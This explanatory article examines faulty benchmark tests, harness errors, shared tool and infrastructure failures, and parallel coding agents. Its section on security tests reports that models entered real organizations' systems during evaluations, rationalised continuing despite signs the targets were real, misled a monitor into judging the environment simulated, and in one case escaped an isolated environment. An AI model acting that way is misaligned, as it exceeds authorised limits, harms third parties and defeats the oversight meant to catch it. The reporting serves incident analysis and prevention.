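Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured how common such details are in SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded milestones. In 25 of them, at least one test depends on a name or file path that the description doesn't contain and an agent can't infer. Parts of a project with such a test failed in 80.6% of published runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Those parts might also have been harder, so Ding removed a single hidden name from the reference solutions, and the tests then failed to compile in 126 of 128 cases.

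### Early warnings

Researchers who ran many attempts at each problem noticed faulty tests years ago. For *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had models attempt some problems 10,000 times. Llama-3-70B eventually found the expected answer to all but one of 128 school mathematics problems, and the answer key for that one was wrong.

Brown and colleagues also ran the CodeContests test suites on solutions that the benchmark lists as correct. On 35 of 122 problems, the tests rejected at least one of these solutions. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but their tests accepted only one. Other tests used inputs that broke the rules in the problem description, such as a zero where the number had to be positive.

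On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, 11.3% of the problems had flaky tests, which can give different results for the same program. Some of these tests occasionally rejected even the reference solution. Flaky tests do less harm to a group of agents than a hidden name does. If a correct program passes a flaky suite half the time, ten correct attempts have a 99.9% chance of including at least one that passes. But repeated attempts also give unstable programs more chances to pass. Two of the issues involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, and programs that didn't sort the items passed on some runs and failed on others.

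### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had tried to remove faulty tasks in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the highest score on it was 80.9%, only six percentage points higher than six months earlier, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

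It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of them:

- in 35.5%, the tests required details of the original fix, such as `get_annotation`;
- in 18.8%, the tests checked features missing from the description;
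- the other 5.1% had various other flaws.

An example of a missing feature comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. One pull request fixed three issues with the same function. Its tests cover all three, but the task description includes only one. Models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which a good model often fails and where faulty tests are therefore most likely. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. o3 consistently solved the other 362, so few of them can be impossible, but their tests may be weak enough to accept incorrect programs.

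Even 16.4% would severely limit a group of agents. Suppose an agent can't pass any of the 82 tasks with faulty tests and solves 90% of the rest. One attempt then fails on 24.8% of all tasks, while five independent attempts all fail on 16.4%. Faulty tests cause about two thirds of the single agent's failures, so the beta factor is 66%, and a sixth attempt would solve almost no additional tasks. Now that the cause is known, it belongs in the fault tree as a separate event.

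Some models pass such tasks because they remember the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't clearly call for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A developer comparing models by their scores would mistake this memory for better programming.

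OpenAI carried out the audit, and the company has an interest in finding fault with tasks its models fail. But the audit also cast doubt on OpenAI's models' successes, and the code and tests behind its examples are public. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

### The replacement

SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from changes to larger projects. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, experts rewrite the problem description, add a list of requirements and check the tests for relevance and flakiness. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken.

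In this audit, an automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways. Agents based on its Codex system ran tests and studied each project's code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers examined each task and formed their own opinions before looking at the filter's analysis.

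| Reviewers | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 | Share where weak tests were the main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% | 4.1% |
| Five engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% | 9.4% |

Without the tasks whose main flaw was weak tests, the two reviews put the share of broken tasks at 23.3% and 24.7%. These tasks had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions.

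Models can pass some of the tasks judged broken. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% corresponds to about 587 tasks. The first review judged roughly 170 tasks broken for reasons other than weak tests, and if no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be 561. The best model must therefore have passed at least 26 of them, perhaps by guessing or remembering the missing details. The estimate of broken tasks could also be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not selected.

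An earlier warning came from outside the company. The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported a check of 100 random tasks done with Claude's help. In one task, from a program called Flipt, the original programmer had made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return true. But the test requires it to return false, so any agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

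The post found that tests were more often too lenient than too strict. This may be because its author picked tasks at random, while OpenAI's first audit started from problems that a model had failed, which will turn up many false rejects and few false accepts. A commenter on the post who had checked the whole benchmark put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%, close to OpenAI's figure when weak tests are excluded.

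The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in July.

### Blaming the model first

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, recorded the faults in their own tests. In ten of their tasks, agents repair scientific software that no longer runs. In another 13, agents build an engineering or business program, such as a circuit simulator or an accounting system, from a specification. Hidden verifiers grade the results.

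The researchers recorded 28 defects while building and auditing these verifiers, including 24 that rejected correct work and two that accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. The count isn't an error rate, and false rejects may dominate it partly because an unexpected failure attracts more attention than an unexpected success.

Some of the defects were impossible requirements. For several tasks, the specification prescribed a numerical method and the verifier set a limit on the error. Liu and colleagues solved every case by the prescribed method, measured the error, and found that it exceeded four of the limits.

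Agreement among the agents exposed other defects. Three models calculated identical foreign-currency amounts that differed from the reference answers because the reference program had used a scale factor that the specification didn't define. In an industrial control task, three models produced identical logs in which events happened one cycle earlier than in the reference log. The reference program, unlike the models, had not followed the specification's worked example. Running the reference program through the verifier could not reveal this mismatch, because the same program had generated the expected answers. Comparing its output with a result worked out by hand from the specification would have revealed it.

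But agreement among agents doesn't prove that the verifier is wrong. In another case, four programs produced the same wrong number, while the reference was correct. The reference had repaired a polygon with crossing edges before measuring its area, while the grading procedure measured the polygon without repairing it.

### A harness that failed every program

An error in the harness can affect far more tests than a single wrong answer does. One such error occurred in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), which examined whether an independent agent writes better tests than the agent that wrote the program. The experiment used three small Python services. Sion and April wrote one, for documents and payments, and models from Mistral and Qwen wrote the other two, for room bookings and equipment loans.

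Each service had a specification with ten requirements, a reference program, a few visible tests and a larger hidden set. Each also had 14 to 17 seeded faults, for a total of 46 across the services. Each fault was a small change to the reference program that the visible tests missed and the hidden tests caught. For example, a payment system may use a key to recognize a repeated request, so that a retry doesn't charge the customer twice. The specification tied that key to the user, but one seeded fault tied it to the login session.

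A builder agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote a program and its own tests for each service. A verifier agent, which had not seen the builder's conversation or tests, then wrote more tests. In most conditions the verifier was another copy of Sonnet, and in one it was GPT-5.5. If a verifier's test failed, the builder received a description of the failure and could change its program or object. Sion and April ran each service five times, for 15 runs in total. The table shows how many seeded faults each set of tests detected, and how many of the 15 correct programs it would have blocked from release.

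| Author of the tests | Material the author had | Seeded faults detected | Correct programs blocked | Blocked after fixing the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Specification, visible tests and program | 85.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet verifier | Specification | 90.6% | 13 | 6 |
| Sonnet verifier | Specification and program | 93.7% | 11 | 6 |
| Sonnet verifier | Specification, then program | 95.4% | 14 | 8 |
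| GPT-5.5 verifier | Specification, then program | 85.1% | 4 | 0 |

Starting a new conversation improved detection even though the model was the same. The Sonnet verifier with both stages did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on one and equally well on 34. The improvement was in the documents and booking services. On equipment loans, the builder's tests and all the Sonnet verifiers detected the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

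The builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs, but its tests had gaps. The builder tied the payment key to the user, as the specification required, but didn't test for this. If someone later broke that part, the builder's tests would still pass. For this fault and a similar one, the fresh verifier caught six of ten cases, and the builder caught none.

In 91% of runs where the verifiers worked from the specification alone, they raised at least one question that it left open, such as whether an empty payment key is valid. Answering such a question before the tests are final can prevent a false reject.

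Changing the model didn't help. GPT-5.5 detected 13 faults less often than Sonnet did and none more often. But the study compared only these two models, and GPT-5.5 may have been weaker at this task, so the result doesn't show that a different model is generally a worse check.

The harness error made the verifiers look much less reliable than they were. Programmers often write one test that runs with many inputs, and the harness has to supply each input. This harness called such tests without input, so they stopped with an error on every program. Sion and April had run all the tests on the reference program and counted 323 of the verifiers' tests as invalid because they failed. The harness error caused 282 of those failures.

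The check against the reference program had therefore worked, but the researchers mistook the failures for errors by the verifiers. They learned the real cause from the builder in one booking run, which replied that the tests had failed because the harness had called them without their arguments, and left its program unchanged. No builder broke a correct program because of the bad tests.

After the researchers fixed the harness and rescored the same tests, the verifier with both stages detected 96% of the faults. It still blocked eight of the 15 correct programs, although under 1% of its tests were wrong. Because a suite rejects a program if any test fails, a suite of 100 tests that each have an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong rejects a correct program about half the time (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50%).

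No builder produced a faulty program, so the study couldn't measure how often the tests would have blocked one. It shows only that the tests detect deliberately inserted faults and sometimes block correct programs.

### Finding the fault in the tests

A developer can investigate a suspicious task by running a known correct solution through the harness, by running it repeatedly, and by comparing the agents' failed attempts. These are the results to expect:

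| Cause of the failures | Reference solution | Repeated runs of it | Agents' attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness can't run a test | Fails | Always fail | All fail that test |
| Flaky test | Passes or fails | Sometimes fail | Some fail, at random |
| Test needs a name that appears only in the reference | Passes | Always pass | Nearly all fail that test |
| Reference and test contain the same mistake | Passes | Always pass | Correct attempts fail that test |
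| Task is too hard for the model | Passes | Always pass | All fail, on the same test or different ones |

Running a reference solution would have revealed the wrong answer keys and the broken harness, but it can't reveal that a test requires a name the task description leaves out. SWE-bench includes only tests that the original fix passes, so the original fix passes the Pylint and Flipt tests too. A better way to find hidden requirements is to have someone who has read only the task description write a second solution. If that solution is correct but fails a test, the test requires something the description doesn't mention.

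The reference solution can also be too permissive. In Sion and April's study, some verifiers' tests required the documents service to accept passwords made of characters that a computer can't encode. The specification doesn't settle whether it should. Because the reference program accepted them, the tests looked valid, and they blocked two correct programs.

Running the reference solution repeatedly finds flaky tests, but it doesn't help find tests that are wrong in the same way every time. Rare failures also take many runs to show up. If a suite wrongly fails 5% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 40% in ten runs and 92% in 50. The developer should repeat the runs under the same conditions as the agents' attempts, because memory and time limits can also cause failures.

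Comparing failed attempts is the best way to find hidden requirements, because the error messages can distinguish the cases in the last three rows of the table. If 50 attempts stop because a function called `get_annotation` is missing, and the issue never mentions that function, the test is at fault. If they all return the same unexpected number, the reference may be wrong or the agents may share a mistake, so somebody has to work out the right answer from the description. The comparison can miss a faulty test if one agent remembers the original fix and passes. It also can't find tests that are too weak, so the developer should check some successful attempts as well.

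Keeping hidden requirements out of the tests takes less work. *Relic* (2026) recommends that "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If the description requires a program to read all valid files in JSON, a common data format, the hidden tests can use any valid JSON file, but they can't fairly require the program to read another format.

A language model can help apply this rule. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) uses a model to rate tests against the task description on a four-point scale. The lowest rating goes to tests that check only what the description states, and the highest to tests that depend on details of the programmer's fix, such as a private function or a name the description doesn't mention. For *BackendForge* (2026), one agent looked for new tests that the reference program failed, and another compared those tests with the written specification. The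 second agent rejected 113 of them, often because they required behavior that the specification didn't clearly support.

Developers can also add the missing names to the description, and Ding has published these additions for the affected tasks. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that the requirements lists in SWE-Bench Pro often go well beyond what the tests need and describe details of the original fix that no test checks. Following such a list leaves an agent less of the problem to solve and gives parallel agents less room to solve it differently.

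## Tool faults and misconfigured environments that reach every agent

The broken harness in Sion and April's study affected how agents' finished programs were judged. A faulty tool or execution environment causes problems earlier, while the agents are still working.

Suppose five agents use the same service to look up an exchange rate and convert an invoice. If the service is down, all five get an error message and none can finish. This is a loud fault, as are timeouts and crashes. If the service returns the rate for the wrong currency, all five arrive at the same wrong total. This is a silent fault, meaning a wrong result in the expected format.

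The software between a tool and an agent can hide the tool's errors. For example, if a search program returns an empty list whenever its connection times out, the agent may conclude that nobody has written about the subject.

### The ceiling set by a shared tool

Suppose each of five agents fails on 30% of tasks, independently, and a perfect selector always finds a correct result if there is one. The group then fails only when all five agents fail, so it succeeds with probability

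1 − 0.3⁵ = 0.9976

Now suppose that every agent needs one tool, which works on 98% of tasks. The tool is a functional dependency, like the electricity supply of two pumps, and the group succeeds with probability

0.98 × 0.9976 = 0.9776

| Agents | Tool always works | One tool, working on 98% of tasks | Two such tools that fail independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 68.6% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 95.4% | 97.3% |
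| 5 | 99.8% | 97.8% | 99.7% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 98.0% | 99.96% |

Outages raise a single agent's failure rate only from 30% to 31.4%, but they raise the rate for the group of five from 0.24% to 2.24%, about nine times as high. A developer who tests one agent at a time could easily overlook the tool as a source of failure. With one tool, adding agents cannot raise the success rate above 98%, but four agents with two tools succeed on 99.2% of tasks.

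Combined availability can fall to 98% even when no single tool is particularly bad. If an agent needs a model, a search engine, a container and a package registry (a website that supplies software components), and each works on 99.5% of tasks, all four work on 0.995⁴ = 98.0% of them.

The same ceiling applies if the tool returns a wrong value on 2% of tasks and every agent accepts it, because the selector then has no correct result to find. But the developer may not know that anything went wrong. If the agents' own mistakes never match, all five agree only when they are all right, with probability 0.98 × 0.7⁵ = 0.165, or when they all accept the tool's wrong value, with probability 0.02. A unanimous answer is therefore wrong 11% of the time, whereas it would always be right without the tool's errors.

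### Memory limits on a terminal benchmark

Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks, such as compiling a program, that agents carry out by typing commands. When Anthropic ran version 2.0 on a cluster of cloud computers, up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the problem to how the cluster enforced its memory and processor limits.

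Container software has separate settings for the resources it reserves for a container and the limit at which it kills that container. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended amount for each task, so a brief rise in memory use above that amount could end an attempt that might have succeeded. The company that hosts the benchmark's official runs tolerates brief excesses.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource levels, from the strict limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

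| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within the range of chance |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Tripling the resource limit removed nearly two thirds of the errors but had no clear effect on the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limit altogether reduced errors by only another 1.6 percentage points but raised the score by almost 4. The extra resources let agents use methods that were impossible within the lower limits, such as installing large software packages, so that part of the gain came from making the test easier rather than from repairing a fault.

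One task is to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models begin by installing the usual Python data analysis packages, and under a tight memory limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. Several copies of a model that starts with the large installation are likely to crash at the same step. Adding a different model can help, because the limit only blocks the approach that installs the packages.

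To estimate a beta factor, a developer would need to know how often all attempts at the same task crash, which Anthropic's average scores don't show. If errors hit 5.8% of attempts at random, five attempts would all crash less than once in a million tasks. If the same tasks crashed every time, all attempts would fail on 5.8% of tasks, however many were made. The actual rate is probably between these two, since brief memory spikes vary between attempts but a large installation exceeds the limit every time.

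The harness can record that the container ran out of memory, but this counts only as a failed task in the score. Anthropic recommends being skeptical of leaderboard differences below three percentage points unless the resource settings are known to match.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic made ten attempts at each of 227 problems and found that giving agents five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The effect went in the same direction for several Claude models, but Anthropic had not rigorously tested other companies' models.

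The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set resource limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with generous resources, then chose limits that did not affect the results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model or answers that exceed its length limit. But the maintainers also repaired some tasks and removed those that had become too easy, so the new limits may not account for all of the improvement.

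### One oversized file at Cloudflare

On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which delivers web pages and protects sites from attacks, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. About a fifth of all websites use Cloudflare's services, according to Semafor's *Cloudflare outage takes down large parts of the internet* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reports that the downtime lasted about five and a half hours and also affected OpenAI's video service Sora. Users also reported problems with Character AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

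The company's own account, Cloudflare (2025), describes how the fault spread:

1. Engineers changed the permissions on a database.
2. A query that listed the traits used to recognize automated visitors, or bots, began to return duplicates.
3. The resulting file contained more than 200 traits instead of about 60. The traffic software could hold at most 200.
4. Cloudflare's systems sent the file to every machine in the network, as they do with a new version every few minutes.
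5. The traffic software crashed when it read the file, and visitors saw error pages.

Cloudflare has data centers around the world, so losing one does not have to stop the service. This did not help here because every machine received the same file. The duplicated traits were the root cause, and the automatic distribution was the coupling factor.

The file crashed the new version of the traffic software, which Cloudflare was still moving its customers to. The old version failed silently. It kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned away many real people. Customers on the old version who didn't use the score noticed nothing.

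ChatGPT and Claude both depended on the same supplier, so switching from one to the other during the outage might not have helped. These reports mainly concern services that people use directly. Agents usually reach a model through an API, which may take a different route, so a program that could call both companies' models may have kept working. But even with a working model, an agent that had to read the web could have lost access to many pages.

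A second model provider can protect a developer much less well if both providers depend on the same supplier. Suppose each provider is unavailable for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours. If their outages are independent, both are down at once for only 13 minutes a year. The main part of Cloudflare's outage lasted from 11:20 to 14:30 UTC, or 190 minutes. If an outage of that length stopped both providers, their joint downtime would rise to nearly three and a half hours. The second provider would still spare the developer more than 40 hours of downtime that year.

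If both providers need Cloudflare, one outage there can stop both, so the structural cut is one instead of two, as with two APIs that draw on one database. A developer can only discover this by asking each provider about its suppliers or watching what happens during an outage.

### Security tests connected to the internet

AI companies test how well new models can attack computer systems so they can plan safeguards before the models' release. In a capture-the-flag test, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from another machine. The test environment is usually meant to be cut off from the internet.

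Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had entered real organizations' systems during such tests. All four companies had used environments from Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests run in misconfigured environments. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. When Claude found real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorized access, affecting three organizations. In one incident, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. A later Anthropic assessment reported a fourth incident,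 from January 2026, that the first search had missed.

The other companies gave less detail. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a misconfigured test environment and a Meta spokesperson's statement blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Google confirmed its case in September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal. Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) quotes Google's statement that Gemini had entered three websites it thought were within the scope of its test.

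| Company | Was the internet open by mistake? | Did a fictional target share a real company's name? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, in all four incidents | Yes, in at least one incident |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Not stated |
| Google | Irregular says it was the same issue as at the other companies | Yes, in one of three cases |

The answer in the last cell comes from the Wall Street Journal's report, as summarized in Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. In the other two cases, Gemini searched the web for the company's name and reached other organizations' systems.

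The statements therefore show that the companies shared a supplier, and three of the four describe the same kind of fault, but this doesn't establish that one mistake caused every incident. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August before Google's disclosure, says that all the disclosures concern one underlying issue from a single test scenario, in which the fictional company's name matched a real web address. That fits the similar accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its first three incidents arose in three different scenarios.

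Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, saying that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The Record also notes that Irregular did not say how many incidents there had been.

Anthropic's earliest known incident dates from January, and Google's three date from May. One wrong setting could have gone unnoticed for months, or staff could have made the same mistake in several environments. Correcting a single wrong setting would be enough, but if staff repeated the mistake, every new environment would need its own check.

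Two other incidents from the same summer had different causes. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown weakness to escape an isolated environment and reach the AI platform Hugging Face. Some of the UK AI Security Institute's agents targeted real people and organizations after the institute had deliberately given them internet access.

Models from four companies made similar mistakes in Irregular's environments, so using different models gave little protection. But the open connection rarely led to an intrusion. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first count was six in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A shared fault can therefore reach many agents and mislead only a few, but with so many runs, those few were enough to do real harm.

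### Whether agents notice a fault

An agent can miss a wrong value more easily than an error message. Kraishan's experiments with faulty tools and Shah and Ozgur's experiments with a false article both suggest that agents tend to accept false results that look plausible.

In the security tests, by contrast, the agents' tools returned accurate information about real systems, but their prompt included the false statement that the internet was unavailable. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to this statement and considered them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In a later assessment, it put more of the blame on the models, finding that they had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued the task recklessly.

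This conclusion rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through the original run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was on the real internet, it acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was real but assumed that the test permitted the attack. It attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorized.

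One model stopped during the original incident after identifying its target as real. That may have been chance, since it continued in most of the reruns.

When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results without the rest of the run, the copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system. A second copy of the same model can therefore be a useful check on a tool's output, but less so if it also reads the first agent's explanation. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning had persuaded it that the environment was simulated.

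Newer models may do better. In a simulated version of one of the tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the models correctly identified the environment as a simulation before they acted. The experiment also measured how often models acted harmfully, not how often they notice that a tool has returned a wrong value.

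A group of agents catches more faults than a single agent only if its members notice different ones. Suppose each of five agents notices 20% of wrong values. If they do so independently, at least one agent notices 67% of the wrong values (1 − 0.8⁵). If all five notice the same 20%, the group does no better than a single agent. A developer can measure this overlap by planting wrong values in a tool's output, as with the altered documents, and recording which agents object to each one.

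### When a retry helps

Repeating a failed call is the simplest remedy for a fault that produces a visible error, and it works well if the cause passes quickly. If each call fails 2% of the time, independently, three consecutive calls will all fail about eight times in a million. But during a long outage, all three fail for the same reason. An agent that runs out of memory during a large installation will also fail again if it repeats the same command in the same container.

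The early part of Cloudflare's outage mixed the two. A database query rebuilt the bot-detection file every five minutes, and at first the file was faulty only when the query ran on a part of the database that engineers had already updated. The network therefore recovered and failed repeatedly, which made Cloudflare's engineers suspect an attack. A retry could succeed during a recovery. Once every part of the database had the new permissions, every new file was faulty and retrying no longer helped.

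Retries can also delay a recovery. After Cloudflare restored a good file, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the dashboard that customers use to manage their sites, and normal access didn't return until about 15:30 UTC. Parallel agents can create the same problem. If 1,000 agents each try a call five times, a struggling service receives 5,000 calls. Developers usually make each agent wait longer after every failure and add a random delay so that the agents don't all retry at once.

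A silent fault doesn't trigger a retry, because the tool returns no error. If an agent repeats the call anyway and gets the same wrong exchange rate, it may take the second result as confirmation of the first.

### A second tool as a backup or a check

A developer can protect against outages by calling a second tool only when the first one fails, or protect against wrong values by calling both every time and comparing the results. Suppose each tool is unavailable on 2% of tasks and gives a wrong value in 1% of its results. Suppose also that the tools fail independently and that their wrong values never match.

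| Arrangement | Correct value | Wrong value | No accepted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 97.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Second tool used only as a backup | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.04% |
| Two tools that must both answer and agree | 94.1% | 0% | 5.9% |
| Two tools that must agree, or one if the other is down | 98.0% | 0.04% | 2.0% |

The backup almost eliminates missing values but doesn't reduce the wrong ones. Requiring two matching values eliminates the wrong ones but nearly triples the share of tasks without an accepted value, because an outage of either tool now stops the agents. The last arrangement avoids most of both problems but needs twice as many calls as a single tool. When two values differ, somebody still has to find out which is right. Some differences will be harmless, such as two exchange rates recorded a minute apart.

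These figures no longer hold if both exchange-rate services buy their data from the same company. Comparing the two services would not catch that company's errors, because both would repeat them, and an outage at the company could stop both services.

A backup that isn't fully independent can still be worth having. At 13:05 UTC, Cloudflare's engineers moved two services to an earlier version of the traffic software. That version also read the faulty file but didn't crash, so the move reduced the errors. For agents that act on a tool's results, however, a plausible but wrong score from a backup could do more harm than an error message that stops them.

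### Checks with a known answer

A developer can also test a tool with a question whose answer is already known. This is most useful for catching a silent fault that affects every result. A single request from a known human visitor would have revealed that the old Cloudflare software was giving everyone a score of zero. If a tool is wrong on only 2% of questions, a developer would need 149 different questions for a 95% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 95%). Finding one error would still not identify every question the fault affects.

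The check should examine the tool's own output instead of the agent's final answer. In an explanation quoted by Willison, Anthropic said its tests had missed a decline in Claude's answers that users reported in 2025, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. An agent can likewise reach the right answer despite one bad tool result, so a test of final answers may pass while the tool is faulty.

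A check can sometimes catch a bad file without knowing exactly what the correct one should contain. Cloudflare's file contained more than three times the usual number of traits, so a limit on how much it could change between versions would have blocked it. Cloudflare has since promised to check the files it generates itself as strictly as those from users. The outage ended after engineers replaced the new file with an earlier working version they had kept. Trying each new file on a few machines first would add protection but delay the updates Cloudflare needs to keep up with new bots.

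The security tests needed a check of the environment's isolation before the agents started. In this check, a program inside the environment tries to reach an approved outside address, and if it connects, the isolation is broken. One attempt can reveal an open path that reading the agents' records might miss for months. If one run in 10,000 involved an intrusion, staff would have to examine about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one. Anthropic says that carefully validating every internet path before the tests, along with live monitoring, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

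Irregular plans to check the names of fictional companies before each run, because someone may register a matching web address after the test's designers have chosen a name. That would protect the company whose name matches, but not the organizations that models reached by other routes. Blocking the internet connection protects all of them. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. For those tests, the developer has to list the permitted addresses and confirm that the environment blocks the rest. The developer also has to repeat that confirmation after every change to the environment, because someone may have opened a connection since the last check.

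## Sixteen coding agents stopped by one compiler bug

In most of the earlier cases, agents did the same task so that their results could be checked against one another. Agents can also divide a project to finish it sooner. But if they all have to get past the same obstacle, sixteen agents may make no more progress than one.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, describes how the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor. It can also build the database SQLite and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of the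 tests in most compiler test suites.

### Many failing tests, then one kernel

Each agent worked in its own container on its own copy of the code, then merged its changes into a shared version. Agents claimed tasks themselves, without a lead agent to assign them, by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second one choose another.

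This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent moved on to a different open-source program and tried to get it to compile.

The kernel was harder to divide among the agents because its thousands of source files have to work together as one program. If the kernel crashes early in startup, nobody can tell whether the later parts work. Carlini found that every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and then overwrote the other agents' changes.

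Suppose a compiler has 32 bugs that each take an hour to fix. If they appear one at a time, the work takes 32 hours, whether there is one agent or sixteen. If sixteen agents can each work on a different bug, it takes two hours.

### Building most of the kernel with GCC

Carlini's remedy used GCC, an established compiler that already builds Linux correctly. Compiled files from both compilers can go into one kernel, so he wrote a test harness that mixed them:

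1. The harness picks a random subset of the kernel's files for the new compiler and builds the rest with GCC.
2. If the resulting kernel works, the bug isn't in that subset.
3. If the kernel fails, the harness rebuilds some of the subset with GCC. If the kernel now works, the trouble is among the files that changed compiler. Repeating this narrows the search.
4. The agent fixes the bug it has located, while other agents search different subsets.

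A small example shows how this separates the bugs. Suppose the kernel has 100 files, the new compiler mistranslates three of them, and any one of the three is enough to make the kernel fail. An agent gives a random ten files to the new compiler. The probability that those ten include exactly one of the three is

3 × (10/100) × (90/99) × (89/98) = 0.248

The fractions are the chances that one particular faulty file is in the subset and the other two are not. The factor of three accounts for the fact that any of the three faulty files could be the one in the subset. The same method gives the other values in the table.

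| Files built by the new compiler | No faulty file | Exactly one | Two or three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.7% | 24.8% | 2.6% |
| 33 | 29.6% | 45.1% | 25.3% |
| 50 | 12.1% | 37.9% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last row shows the situation where the agents got stuck. When GCC compiles all but a random tenth of the files, most builds work, but 91% of the failed builds contain exactly one faulty file. Switching half of the remaining suspect files to GCC each time then finds the faulty one in at most four more builds.

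If sixteen agents each draw their own ten files, about four of them will have a failing build. Each faulty file has an 81% chance of being in at least one agent's subset, and there is a 54% chance that all three are. Any faulty files the agents miss can appear in the next draw. Two agents may still fix the same bug, because one compiler bug can break several files.

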